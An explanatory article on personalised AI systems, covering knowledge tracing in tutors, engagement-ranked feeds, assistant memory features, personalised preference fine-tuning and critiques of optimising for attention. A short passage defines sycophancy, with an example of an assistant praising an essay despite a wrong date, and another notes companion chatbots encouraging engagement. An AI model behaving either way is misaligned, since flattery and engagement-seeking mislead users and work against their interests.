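# Personalised AI systems: tailoring to the individual, users as co-designers, and common standards

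## What it means to personalise an AI system

A personalised AI system uses information about a user to change how it behaves for that user. For example, tutoring software may set a harder exercise for a student who has just solved three easy ones, a video app may order clips by what the viewer watched last week, and a chat assistant may leave the meat out of a recipe because the user once mentioned being vegetarian. A user profile is the information a system holds or has inferred about one person, which may include remembered conversations.

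Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, began without personalisation, so everyone got the same defaults. Developers adjust these models to fit human values and preferences, a process called alignment. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that alignment has mostly given hundreds of millions of people one shared set of defaults, typically based on feedback from fewer than a hundred people. They compare a model with shared defaults to an off-the-shelf suit, which may fit people of average build well, and a personalised model to a bespoke one. On their definition, a personalised model must adapt to its user, so choosing a ready-made model that suits one's community does not count as personalisation.

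### One user, three systems

Ana, a hypothetical student, is learning to program in Python. In one evening she practises with an AI tutor, scrolls through a feed of posts and asks a chat assistant for advice.

The tutor is an example of adaptive learning, in which teaching software chooses tasks, pace or help by estimating what the student knows. It records Ana's answers, the time she takes and the hints she asks for, and infers which skills she has mastered. A classic method is knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Suppose the software puts the chance that Ana understands loops at 50%. Students who understand loops get a certain question right 90% of the time, and those who do not still guess it right 20% of the time. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, and a wrong answer lowers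 it to about 11%. The full method also allows for what she learns from the attempt itself. The software then chooses the next problem to match the new estimate. Its designers want to maximise learning, but no program can observe learning directly, so they use something they can count, such as later correct answers. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes a recent version used in a Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. It pairs a chatbot with an algorithm that picks the next practice problem based partly on the students' exchanges with the chatbot.

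Ana's feed runs on a recommender system, software that selects and orders items for each user. It records what she opens, likes, answers and scrolls past, and for how many seconds she watches. From this it predicts how likely she is to react to each post it could show her. A common design multiplies each predicted chance by a weight and adds up the results:

`score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + ...`

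If the company counts a reply as worth ten likes, a post with a 40% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.5. Another post, with a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, scores 0.6 and ranks higher, although Ana is far less likely to like it. The system changes the order of posts, and since nobody scrolls to the end, the order determines which posts she sees. It usually maximises engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies, watching time and return visits. Kirk and colleagues note that social media feeds optimise the time people spend on the platform because that time brings in advertising revenue.

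The assistant works on text. A language model writes a reply one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word at a time), and for each position it calculates how probable every possible next word is, given the words so far. In symbols this is `p(w_t | w_<t)`, where `w_t` is the next word and `w_<t` stands for all the earlier ones. Kirk and colleagues define a personalised model by adding one term:

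`p(w_t | w_<t, U)`

Here U is the user, so the next word depends on both the conversation and the user. In the simplest arrangement, U is a few remembered facts that the software gives the model as text along with the question. Developers can also adapt the model itself to the user through further training, for instance by preference fine-tuning, which uses people's choices between pairs of answers.

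OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user asking what to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the model produced a general shopping list and left the user to work out which parts were compatible. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and two flash models, recommended a specific trigger, and warned that a single trigger would probably not work with both flashes.

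Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write `r(x, y, u)` for how well a reply y to a request x satisfies user u, and define the ideal model for u as the one whose replies earn the highest average r across requests. Developers can't measure r directly, so they use substitutes such as ratings, choices between answers, or OpenAI's test of whether a reply correctly uses a fact about the user. One person also rarely supplies enough feedback to learn from. Xie and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add feedback from users with similar preferences. The resulting model is therefore fitted partly to those other users.

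Companies can combine the three profiles. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the advertisements and recommendations in their feeds, as Roytburg (2025) reported for *Fortune*. The October 2026 version of the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, by contrast, states that Google does not use chats with its assistant, Gemini, to show advertisements, and that Google will tell users if that changes.

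### Telling and inferring

Personalisation is active when the user says what they want, and passive when the system infers it from behaviour, history or demographics. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives an example of each. A user may actively ask ChatGPT to remember a dietary preference. The passive example is a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and asks weeks later what to have for lunch, and the assistant takes the earlier remark into account. Kirk and colleagues expect more profiling and invasion of privacy when a system infers a person's traits, but think that ratings users give deliberately do more to reinforce selection bias, the narrowing of what a person sees.

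A related distinction is between stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked, and revealed preferences, which are what they appear to want, judged by what they do. Ana, for example, says in a survey that she would like fewer celebrity clips in her feed, but at midnight she watches four of them to the end. She may have watched out of enjoyment, habit or tiredness, and the record would be the same. Engagement data has the same weakness, because an angry reply and a grateful one both count as replies. Kirk and colleagues therefore do not claim that a model personalised to someone, especially from inferred signals, serves interests that the person would endorse on reflection.

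Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the assistant should correct or question them. For example, an assistant is sycophantic if it only praises an essay that relies on a wrong date because Ana, who wrote it, says she is proud of it. Leaving meat out of a vegetarian's recipe is not sycophantic, because nothing needs correcting. But both behaviours can come from the same training, which rewards answers that people like.

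Much of the evidence comes from experiments. A randomised trial assigns people to treatments at random, so the groups start out alike on average and any later gap too large for chance must come from the treatment. Researchers report gains on tests in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a middling student up about four percentile ranks. In the Taipei course, Bastani and Bastani randomly gave students either a fixed order of problems or the adaptive one. The adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher on a final exam taken without AI help, which would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

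### From teaching machines to chat memory

Machines that teach are about a century old. In the 1920s Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, built a device that posed multiple-choice questions and could stay on each one until the student pressed the right key. B. F. Skinner's teaching machines of the 1950s let pupils work at their own speed but took them all through the same series of small steps. Norman Crowder's rival programmes adapted the material more, sending a student who picked a wrong answer to a page about that mistake. The University of Illinois moved such teaching onto a computer in 1960 with its PLATO system, and by the 1990s the "cognitive tutors" from Carnegie Mellon were continually updating an estimate of each student's skills.

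Recommendation grew from a different idea, that of comparing people with one another. A group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto named it collaborative filtering in 1992. Two years later the GroupLens project applied it to Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and predicted how a reader would rate an article from the ratings of readers who had agreed with them before. If Ana and Ben gave the same ratings to nine films, Ben's rating for the tenth is a fair guess at hers. Netflix offered a million dollars in 2006 for a ten per cent improvement in its predictions of star ratings, and paid out in 2009. But commercial systems came to rely on clicks and viewing times, because everyone who uses a service produces them, while few people bother to rate things.

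Chat assistants have made a similar move more quickly. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. The model added notes mainly when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and that note became outdated once the trip was over. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles a profile from past conversations without the user asking. A new version in June 2026 also updates entries as time passes, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

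Competitors followed with their own memory features. Meta AI began remembering details from one-to-one chats at the end of 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). Anthropic's assistant, Claude, gained the ability to refer to earlier conversations in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that when Anthropic opened memory to free users in March 2026, it also made it easier to copy and paste in a history from a rival chatbot.

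### What assistants offer at the end of 2026

Memory is now an ordinary feature of the large assistants, which differ in what they draw on and in what they do by default. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It can also use a remembered location or diet in a web search. Google's equivalent, Personal Intelligence, lets Gemini combine a person's email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Google announced it in January for users in the United States (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). In November, Google also began linking Wallet, its payment and ticket app, to the AI Mode of its search engine, with Drive and Gemini itself to follow within weeks (Schenck, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*).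 At work, Microsoft 365 Copilot saves a person's communication style, goals and recurring tasks.

Companies differ in which personalisation features they turn on by default. Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google also turned on learning from past chats by default when it brought the feature to Canada, but users must opt in before Gemini draws on their other Google apps for Personal Intelligence. The companies differ more on sensitive subjects. Claude does not store information on subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user turns that on, and Anthropic rules out storing some items entirely, including immigration status and financial account numbers. Google warns that Gemini, with memory on, may use sensitive information from a person's chats.

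All three companies let people read and correct at least part of their profile. Gemini's Memory summary groups details under headings such as work, relationships and interests. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account outside the United States, although Google officially limited it to paying adults inside the country. These displays are incomplete. OpenAI says that its summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, and that the button "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories made from it. Users can keep a single conversation out of memory by opening a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. Claude users can also switch memory off for one ordinary chat, but only before sending the first message.

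### Four views

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to build. Some think a system should fit the individual because people differ in what they know, need and value. Others distrust any system that learns from what holds people's attention, since attention can be a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection. Advocates of co-design want users to help decide how a system behaves, as well as supply it with data, and can point to feed controls such as Instagram's Your Algorithm as a beginning. Defenders of common standards want some rules, tests, facts and limits to stay the same for every user.

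The disagreement is partly about values, which experiments cannot settle, but much of it is about facts. The case for fitting the system to the person is stronger if students learn more from an adaptive tutor than from a fixed course, and if people prefer a model tailored to them. *PRISM-X* (2026) tested the second claim by having 530 people each rank four models, two of them personalised to that participant. The case is weaker if tailoring makes assistants more sycophantic and users more reliant on them. Distrust of attention as a measure of what users want rests on how engagement-based feeds affect people and how far stated preferences differ from revealed ones. Co-design needs users who adjust the system and do it well. If most people leave the settings alone, or cannot tell when a system is flattering them, more of the protection has to come from standards that nobody can switch off.

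## The case for fitting the system to the person

A system that treats everyone alike still relies on assumptions about its users. A teacher who gives the whole class the same lesson assumes that every student is ready for the next topic. The designers of a chat assistant with shared defaults assume that users prefer a certain length, tone and level of detail. Advocates of personalisation argue that such assumptions are wrong for many users, and that software can now replace them with better ones at little cost. Their argument is oldest in education, where it began with human teachers.

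### Mastery learning and Bloom's two sigmas

In most classrooms, everyone spends the same time on a topic, and some students learn it better than others. Mastery learning holds the standard fixed and lets the time vary. Patrinos, Dinarte and colleagues explain in *Can Tutoring—and Technology—Finally Solve Bloom’s Two Sigma Problem?* that each student must become proficient in a topic before moving to a more advanced one, even if classmates get there sooner. The reasoning is that school subjects build on themselves, so a student who only half understands fractions will need them again in algebra, after the class has moved on.

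In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom published an essay called "The 2 Sigma Problem". He claimed that tutoring could raise students' results two standard deviations ("two sigmas") above those of students in ordinary classes, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 98th. Bloom concluded that most students can learn far more than they do at school but that the cost of tutors prevents it, so he asked for cheaper methods that would come close to tutoring. Developers of teaching software have been trying to provide them ever since. Albert Corbett, one of the inventors of knowledge tracing, claimed in 2001 that computer tutors were "solving the two sigma problem". In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, promoted its AI tutor with a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

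Bloom's figure came almost entirely from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, reviewed both for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024) and found that the experiments were small but well designed. Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils to three weeks of whole-class teaching, mastery learning or tutoring. Fourth- and fifth-graders learned probability, and eighth-graders learned map-making. On the final test, the tutored pupils outscored the whole-class group by about two SD.

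But the tutored pupils had received more than a tutor. Every pupil took a quiz at the end of each unit, and only tutored pupils who scored below 80% (in Anania's study) or 90% (in Burke's) then got feedback on what they had missed and a second quiz with new questions. This added about an hour of teaching a week. The tutors also had special training, and the tutoring replaced ordinary lessons instead of supplementing them.

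The mastery-learning group, which had the feedback and the second quizzes but no tutor, beat the whole-class group by about 1.1 SD. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD of the gain for the tutoring and everything that came with it. The tests also favoured large effects, because they covered only the three weeks' material, on subjects that Anania and Burke had chosen for being unfamiliar. In a 1982 review that von Hippel cites, tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and by 0.27 SD on broader standardised tests.

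Later averages are close to the lower figure. In *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024) pooled 89 randomised trials and found a gain of 0.288 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The gains tended to be largest in the earlier grades, when teachers or teaching assistants did the tutoring, and when sessions took place during school hours at least three days a week.

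Tutoring typically achieves about a seventh of the gain Bloom claimed. That is still a lot by the standards of education research, where most interventions produce 0.1 SD or less. Bloom's result is also encouraging for people who build software, because more than half of the original gain came with quizzes, corrections and further quizzes, which a computer can supply to every student for very little money.

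### Estimating what a student knows

A good tutor also chooses what the student should do next. Bastani and Bastani draw on several theories of how to choose, including "desirable difficulty", "productive struggle" and the "zone of proximal development". All recommend problems that stretch students but suit what they already know. Ana would learn little from a problem she mastered last week or from one far beyond her. To pick the right problem, the software needs an estimate of what she knows.

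Knowledge tracing provides one. The full method, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, adds a learning step to the simple update shown earlier. It dates from Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994) and remains one of the most widely used methods, according to Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*. For each skill, such as writing a loop in Python, the software works with four probabilities:

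- the prior, P(L), is the chance that the student already has the skill;
- the slip rate, S, is the chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly anyway;
- the guess rate, G, is the chance that a student who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway;
- the learning rate, T, is the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up from one attempt and the feedback on it.

Each answer leads to two calculations. The first is Bayes' rule, which revises the estimate in the light of the answer:

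`after a right answer: P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]`

`after a wrong answer: P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]`

The second adds what the student may have learned from the attempt:

`P(L) for the next problem = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer)) × T`

Suppose Ana starts with a prior of 0.4, and the slip rate is 0.1, the guess rate 0.2 and the learning rate 0.15. The probability that she knows loops and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that she doesn't know them but guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If she answers correctly, the chance that she knows loops is 0.36 / 0.48, or 0.75. The learning step then adds 0.25 × 0.15, which brings the estimate to about 0.79.

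If she answers wrongly, she either knows loops and slipped, with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or doesn't know them, with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The chance that she knows loops falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08. The learning step then raises it to 0.22, because she may have learned from the mistake.

In a tutoring system, this estimate helps decide when a student moves on, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains. If the threshold for mastery is 95%, two right answers in a row take Ana just past it. A classmate who gets the first problem wrong needs three right answers after that. In this software version of mastery learning, both students must reach the same threshold, but the classmate does twice as many problems.

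The four numbers come from the records of earlier students. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, fitted them to data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. For factorising polynomials they obtained a prior of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26. In the standard method these values belong to the skill and are the same for every student. Only the sequence of answers is specific to the student, so a quick learner and a slow one who have given the same answers get the same estimate. Some later versions give each student a separate learning rate, which in one study improved predictions more than giving each student a separate prior.

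*Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) notes that the standard method also assumes a student either has a skill or lacks it, never forgets it, and gains nothing from one skill towards another. Adding a fifth probability easily fixes the assumption about forgetting. Badrinath and colleagues cite a comparison in which that change alone was enough to match a neural network on several datasets. Pradhan and colleagues note a harder problem, which is that different sets of values can explain the same answers equally well. The software may then be unable to tell a class that knows the material from one that guesses well.

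A more basic limit is that a right-or-wrong mark contains little information. In one exchange that Bastani and Bastani reproduce, a student's program had a typing error, a "1" in place of an "l" in the name of a list. The student then asked the chatbot sensible questions, including how two similar Python commands differ. Another student asked for a hint, then a bigger hint, then the answer. An automatic marker would fail both attempts, although the two students need quite different help.

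Programming students rarely get a solution right the first time, so Bastani and Bastani argue that ordinary knowledge tracing would estimate that they never master anything. Raising the slip rate, the assumed chance that a student who understands a skill still gets it wrong, would fix this but make a wrong answer very weak evidence. If students who understand loops fail their first attempt 80% of the time, and guessing works 5% of the time, a wrong answer lowers the estimated chance that a student understands loops only from 40% to 36%. For their course in Taipei, they therefore used a language model to assess students' conversations and code edits, and estimated mastery on a continuous scale from those assessments.

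### Whose preferences an assistant follows

Unlike students in a Python course, people who use a chat assistant want different things from it. The case for personalising assistants starts with who decides what a good answer is. Kirk and colleagues call the present reliance on a few developers and a small group of paid raters the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They regard this as a matter of power and representation, because groups have different values and do not take an equal part in developing the models. One of their examples is WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that prioritised Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

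This objection has two parts, and personalisation is the natural remedy for only one of them. The first part is that there are too few raters. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) support this worry mathematically by proving a limit on how far a model's errors on its training data can differ from its errors across the whole population. Collecting more choices from the same raters tightens the limit only up to a point, because those raters may still differ from everyone else. Adding raters tightens it towards zero. For a fixed number of choices, the limit is tightest when each choice comes from a different person. But a developer can recruit a larger and more varied group of raters and still give everyone the same model. In *PRISM-X*, training on the pooled choices of a diverse group did almost as well as adapting to each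 person.

The second part is that even a perfect sample of raters gets averaged. Standard preference fine-tuning gives each reply y to a request x a single score, r(x, y), which is the same for all users, and assumes that people choose between two replies with this probability:

`P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))`

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when the two scores are equal and approaches 100% as the first rises further above the second. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that the scores that best fit the raters' choices reproduce the share of raters who chose each reply. If 70% of raters prefer the shorter of two replies, the trained scores imply a 70% chance that any given user prefers it, including users who never do. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization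 via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who likes formal replies and another who likes casual ones. The shared score is about equal for both styles, and neither user gets what they want.

Barreto and colleagues imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A model that always gives the first answer disappoints 49% of people every time, and a model that alternates disappoints everybody about half the time. No amount of extra data solves this problem. Developers have usually treated such disagreement as noise in the data. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends treating it as information about how people differ. Li and colleagues accept that a common score may be reasonable where people share preferences, such as for factual accuracy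 and safety.

Kirk and colleagues expect assistants to be more useful if they adapt to individuals. An assistant can match the length, style and complexity a person likes, and use facts about them, such as the country whose law applies to their question, their medical history, or how much financial risk they can bear. A second expected benefit is respect for values, since people with different ethical beliefs and customs would no longer all receive answers built around someone else's. Kirk and colleagues add that a model can adapt to a culture and still present several points of view.

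They also expect gains in autonomy, though they admit this may seem odd because personalised advertising and recommendations have often reduced it. They argue that a person who can decide how a model behaves will feel some ownership of it. They compare this to the view that people should choose what they see online, even if others would find it offensive, except for the most harmful and illegal material. This argument is much stronger for active personalisation than for passive, because a user gains little control from a profile that a company has inferred without asking.

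Kirk and colleagues list better access among the benefits to society. Today's models serve some dialects and languages poorly, and a model that adapts to how a person writes could help non-native speakers and people with disabilities. But they also point out that the people whom the defaults suit least have to do the most to adapt the model, so unless it learns from very little feedback, the work falls on the people it was supposed to help. All of these benefits are predictions, which Kirk and colleagues drew from research on earlier technologies and on early attempts to steer language models. How many of them materialise depends partly on how developers personalise the model.

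### Three ways to fit an assistant to its user

The simplest method is to put a profile in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Most commercial assistants work roughly like this. Ana's profile might describe her as a beginner in Python who likes short explanations. *PRISM-X* tested two kinds of profile. One contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. The other was a short description that a language model wrote from the person's demographics, stated preferences, past conversations and ratings.

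A profile is easy to change, and a user can read it. But using one takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the whole text each time. In *PRISM-X*, prompting used 38 times as many tokens (fragments of words) as personalised fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues add that a profile is a fairly fixed picture of someone whose needs may change quickly. A demographic profile also describes a group, so the model has to guess about the person.

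With retrieved memory, the system stores many separate notes or past exchanges and sends the model only the ones that seem relevant to the current question. To find them, it converts each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the question with every stored item, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In a simplified example with two numbers per list, if Ana's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a note at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a note at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0, so the system retrieves the first.

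*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that retrieves the three past choices most similar to the current request and asks a language model to predict from them which reply the user will prefer. This method can miss relevant information that doesn't resemble the request. For example, a question about a party cake may not look much like an old note about a guest's nut allergy, and if the system doesn't retrieve the note, the model answers without it.

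Both of these methods need someone to put the user's preferences into words, or at least to keep examples of them. People often cannot say why they prefer one answer to another. The third method, personalised preference fine-tuning, learns directly from their choices. Li and colleagues developed a version called personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO), which *PRISM-X* later used. It gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that do not correspond to any words. The system places the embedding before the user's request, where it took up as much room as ten tokens in the main experiments. Training adjusts both the embedding and the model until the model's replies fit that user's choices.

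Each training example consists of a request x, the reply y1 that the user chose, the reply y2 that they rejected, and the user's identity u. Training minimises the average of this quantity over all the examples:

`−[ α × log σ(A_user) + (1 − α) × log σ(A_generic) ]`

where

`A_user = β × log[ π(y1 | x, u) / π_base(y1 | x) ] − β × log[ π(y2 | x, u) / π_base(y2 | x) ]`

Here π is the model in training and π_base is a fixed copy of the model from before training. The first fraction is the factor by which the chosen reply's probability has changed since then, and the second is the same for the rejected reply. A_user is positive if training has shifted the model towards what this user chose. Suppose the chosen reply has become twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. With β at 0.5, A_user is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, and σ turns this into 67%, the model's implied probability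 that the user would choose as they did. The higher that probability is, the closer its logarithm is to zero, so minimising the whole expression pushes the probability up.

The number β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. With β at 0.1, the same shift would give only 53%, so training would push the model further to fit the same choices.

A_generic is the same formula, but it replaces the user's own embedding with that of a generic user, whom Li and colleagues number zero. Each choice in the data therefore trains the model twice, once with the embedding of the person who made it and once with the generic embedding. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two, and Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their controlled tests. For a new user, the model uses the generic embedding and behaves much like one with ordinary fine-tuning. If the new user has written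 a few lines about themselves, the model can use those as well.

Li and colleagues tested the method in a simple simulation. They took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They didn't tell the model about length, but after training it wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing at all for the three. For new users, it followed the majority and wrote long summaries.

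Li and colleagues had predicted the empty summaries, because if shorter is always better, the best length is zero. The model had correctly inferred a hidden preference from choices alone and extended it beyond its training data, which contained no empty summaries. But a real person who likes short summaries still wants a summary. Choices between pairs show the direction of someone's preference, but may not show how far they would want the model to take it.

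Here too, any one person provides little feedback, and systems usually make up for this by borrowing from similar users. *PersonalLLM*, a test set with simulated users, is built around this problem. Barreto and colleagues borrow differently, by assuming that everyone's taste is a different mix of the same basic preferences, such as for brevity or warmth. The system learns these preferences from the whole group, and then only has to find the right mix for a new user. Each user's embedding in *PRISM-X* was also a mix of shared parts.

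Personalisation seems to work with little data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), fewer than ten answers from a user were enough to predict their choices 10–15% better than a single model for all users could, while a separate model for each user did poorly. Dong and colleagues found separate models hard to beat: methods that shared information between users did at most 6% better. The amount of data probably explains the difference, since Dong's only set of human choices came from the five people who had made the most comparisons. Sharing information between users looks essential for an ordinary user, who makes few comparisons.

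### How much disagreement there is to serve

Personalisation can help only people whom the common model does not already suit. Suppose ten users each want either short or long answers. If seven want short answers, a common model that always gives short answers suits them, so even perfect personalisation can help only the other three. If nine want short answers, it can help only one, and if all ten do, it can help no one.

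Barreto and colleagues state the general rule. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers the first of two replies. A common model has to pick one reply for everybody, so the best it can do is satisfy this share of people:

`max(average of z, 1 − average of z)`

A model that knows each user can pick separately, and satisfies

`average of max(z, 1 − z)`

The second number is never smaller than the first, and *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) proves the same result for AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Under the formula, the common model loses nothing when users differ only in how strongly they prefer the same reply. If some users prefer the short reply 95% of the time and others only 60% of the time, the short reply is still the better choice for all of them.

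People are also inconsistent, so even perfect personalisation can't satisfy them every time. Suppose each of the ten users goes against their usual preference one time in ten. With a split of seven to three, the common model satisfies them 66% of the time and perfect personalisation 90%. With a split of nine to one, the figures are 82% and 90%.

In real data, people sometimes agree so much that personalisation can add little. Dong and colleagues looked at the five people who had compared the most Reddit summaries and found that a majority vote agreed with each of them 81% to 87% of the time. They doubt that people agree with themselves much more than 90% of the time, so personalisation could raise agreement by roughly three to nine percentage points. In a synthetic dataset built from opposite preferences, the majority matched each user only 51% to 59% of the time. A method can therefore look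 very impressive on synthetic data like this but make little difference to people judging summaries.

Advocates have two good replies. The first is that an average doesn't show who bears the loss. Li and colleagues prove that the larger the majority, the further the common model's assumption is from what the minority wants. In a nine-to-one split, only one person in ten needs help, but the common model is wrong for that person every time. If the same people are in the minority on many questions, because of their language, religion or disability, a small average gain may matter a great deal to them.

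The other reply is that answers differ in many ways at once. Suppose 90% of people agree with the default on each of five features, such as length, tone, difficulty, use of examples and amount of caution. If their preferences on each feature are independent, only 59% agree with the default on all five. With 70% agreement on each, the share falls to 17%. Preferences are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true shares are probably higher, but a default that suits most people in each respect can still suit few of them completely.

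These sums assume that the system correctly identifies what each user wants, but in practice it has to infer this and can be wrong. If it is right for eight users in ten, it satisfies one more than the common model when users split seven to three, and one fewer when they split nine to one. The more users agree, the more accurate a personalised system has to be to be worth having, and the more sensible it is to keep the common default until a user has given clear evidence of wanting something else.

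## The case against learning from what holds attention

Most personalised systems learn from what people do, but critics object that people often do things they would rather not. Such a system learns people's impulses along with their wishes, and a company that earns money from use has little reason to separate the two. Much of the case rests on mathematical models and simulations, which can show how harm would arise but not how often it does.

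### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would be fine, but the host can't tell from an empty bowl whether the guest wants it refilled.

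Kleinberg and colleagues model each user of a feed as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The considered self looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app and whether to continue when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. They also assume that the company wants its users to be happy but can measure only how much they use the feed, so the company takes longer sessions as a sign of greater benefit.

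A simplified example with invented numbers shows how learning from what holds attention can go wrong. Suppose a user stops as soon as they feel no impulse to continue, and items do not lose value as the session goes on. Each item takes time that would have been worth 1 to the user if spent on something else. The "pull" is the chance that the user feels this impulse after an item, so a session lasts 1 / (1 − pull) items on average.

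| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each item | 3 | 1.2 |
| Time cost of each item | 1 | 1 |
| Pull to the next item | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Items per session | 2 | 10 |
| Net benefit per session | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 | 10 × (1.2 − 1) = 2 |

Companies usually choose between designs with an A/B test, a randomised trial of two versions. Feed B would win such a test because it would get five times as much use, although it does its users half as much good.

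The full model adds that people eventually have enough. After each item there is a chance q, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the span, that the considered self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user stays until impulse lets go. The pull, p, is what they call "moreishness". If v is the average value of an item and W the value of the time it takes, the averages for a session are:

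`items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)`

`net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)`

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants and the second covers the overrun. A user who expects a negative net benefit doesn't open the app. More span and more moreishness lengthen the session, but span increases the benefit (as long as items are worth the time) and moreishness reduces it. The company can't tell from session length which it has increased.

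Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. With no pull, the user sees two items and gains 4. A pull of 0.5 gives three items and a gain of 3, and a pull of 0.8 gives six items and a gain of zero. Above 0.8 the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". A company that kept making its feed more moreish would therefore see use triple and then fall to zero. They prove that if moreishness is all the company can change, the setting with the most use leaves the user with no benefit.

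Items that are more gripping may also be more valuable, in which case a little moreishness helps. If the value of an item in this example rises from 3 to 3 + p, the net benefit rises with use until it peaks at a pull of about 0.29, then falls to zero at about 0.85.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that whenever the most-used feed is not the one that benefits users most, it has either more moreish content or a longer span and less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This case can arise without impulse, since the table's calculations would be the same if 0.5 and 0.9 were the chances that the considered self still wants more.

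### What the company earns

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out profit to show that good intentions are not enough. The commercial argument is that a company may want the extra use whether or not it helps anyone. If advertisers pay for each item viewed, Feed B earns five times as much as Feed A.

Assistants can create the same conflict. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that charges for each request. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer who wants a quick answer does not. The company earns more from a long conversation with either. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that AI companions, chatbots used for companionship, encourage engagement and that their makers are developing ways to make money from it, such as limits on dialogue. The conflict is weaker under a flat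 subscription because extra messages cost the company money, but the company still needs people to renew.

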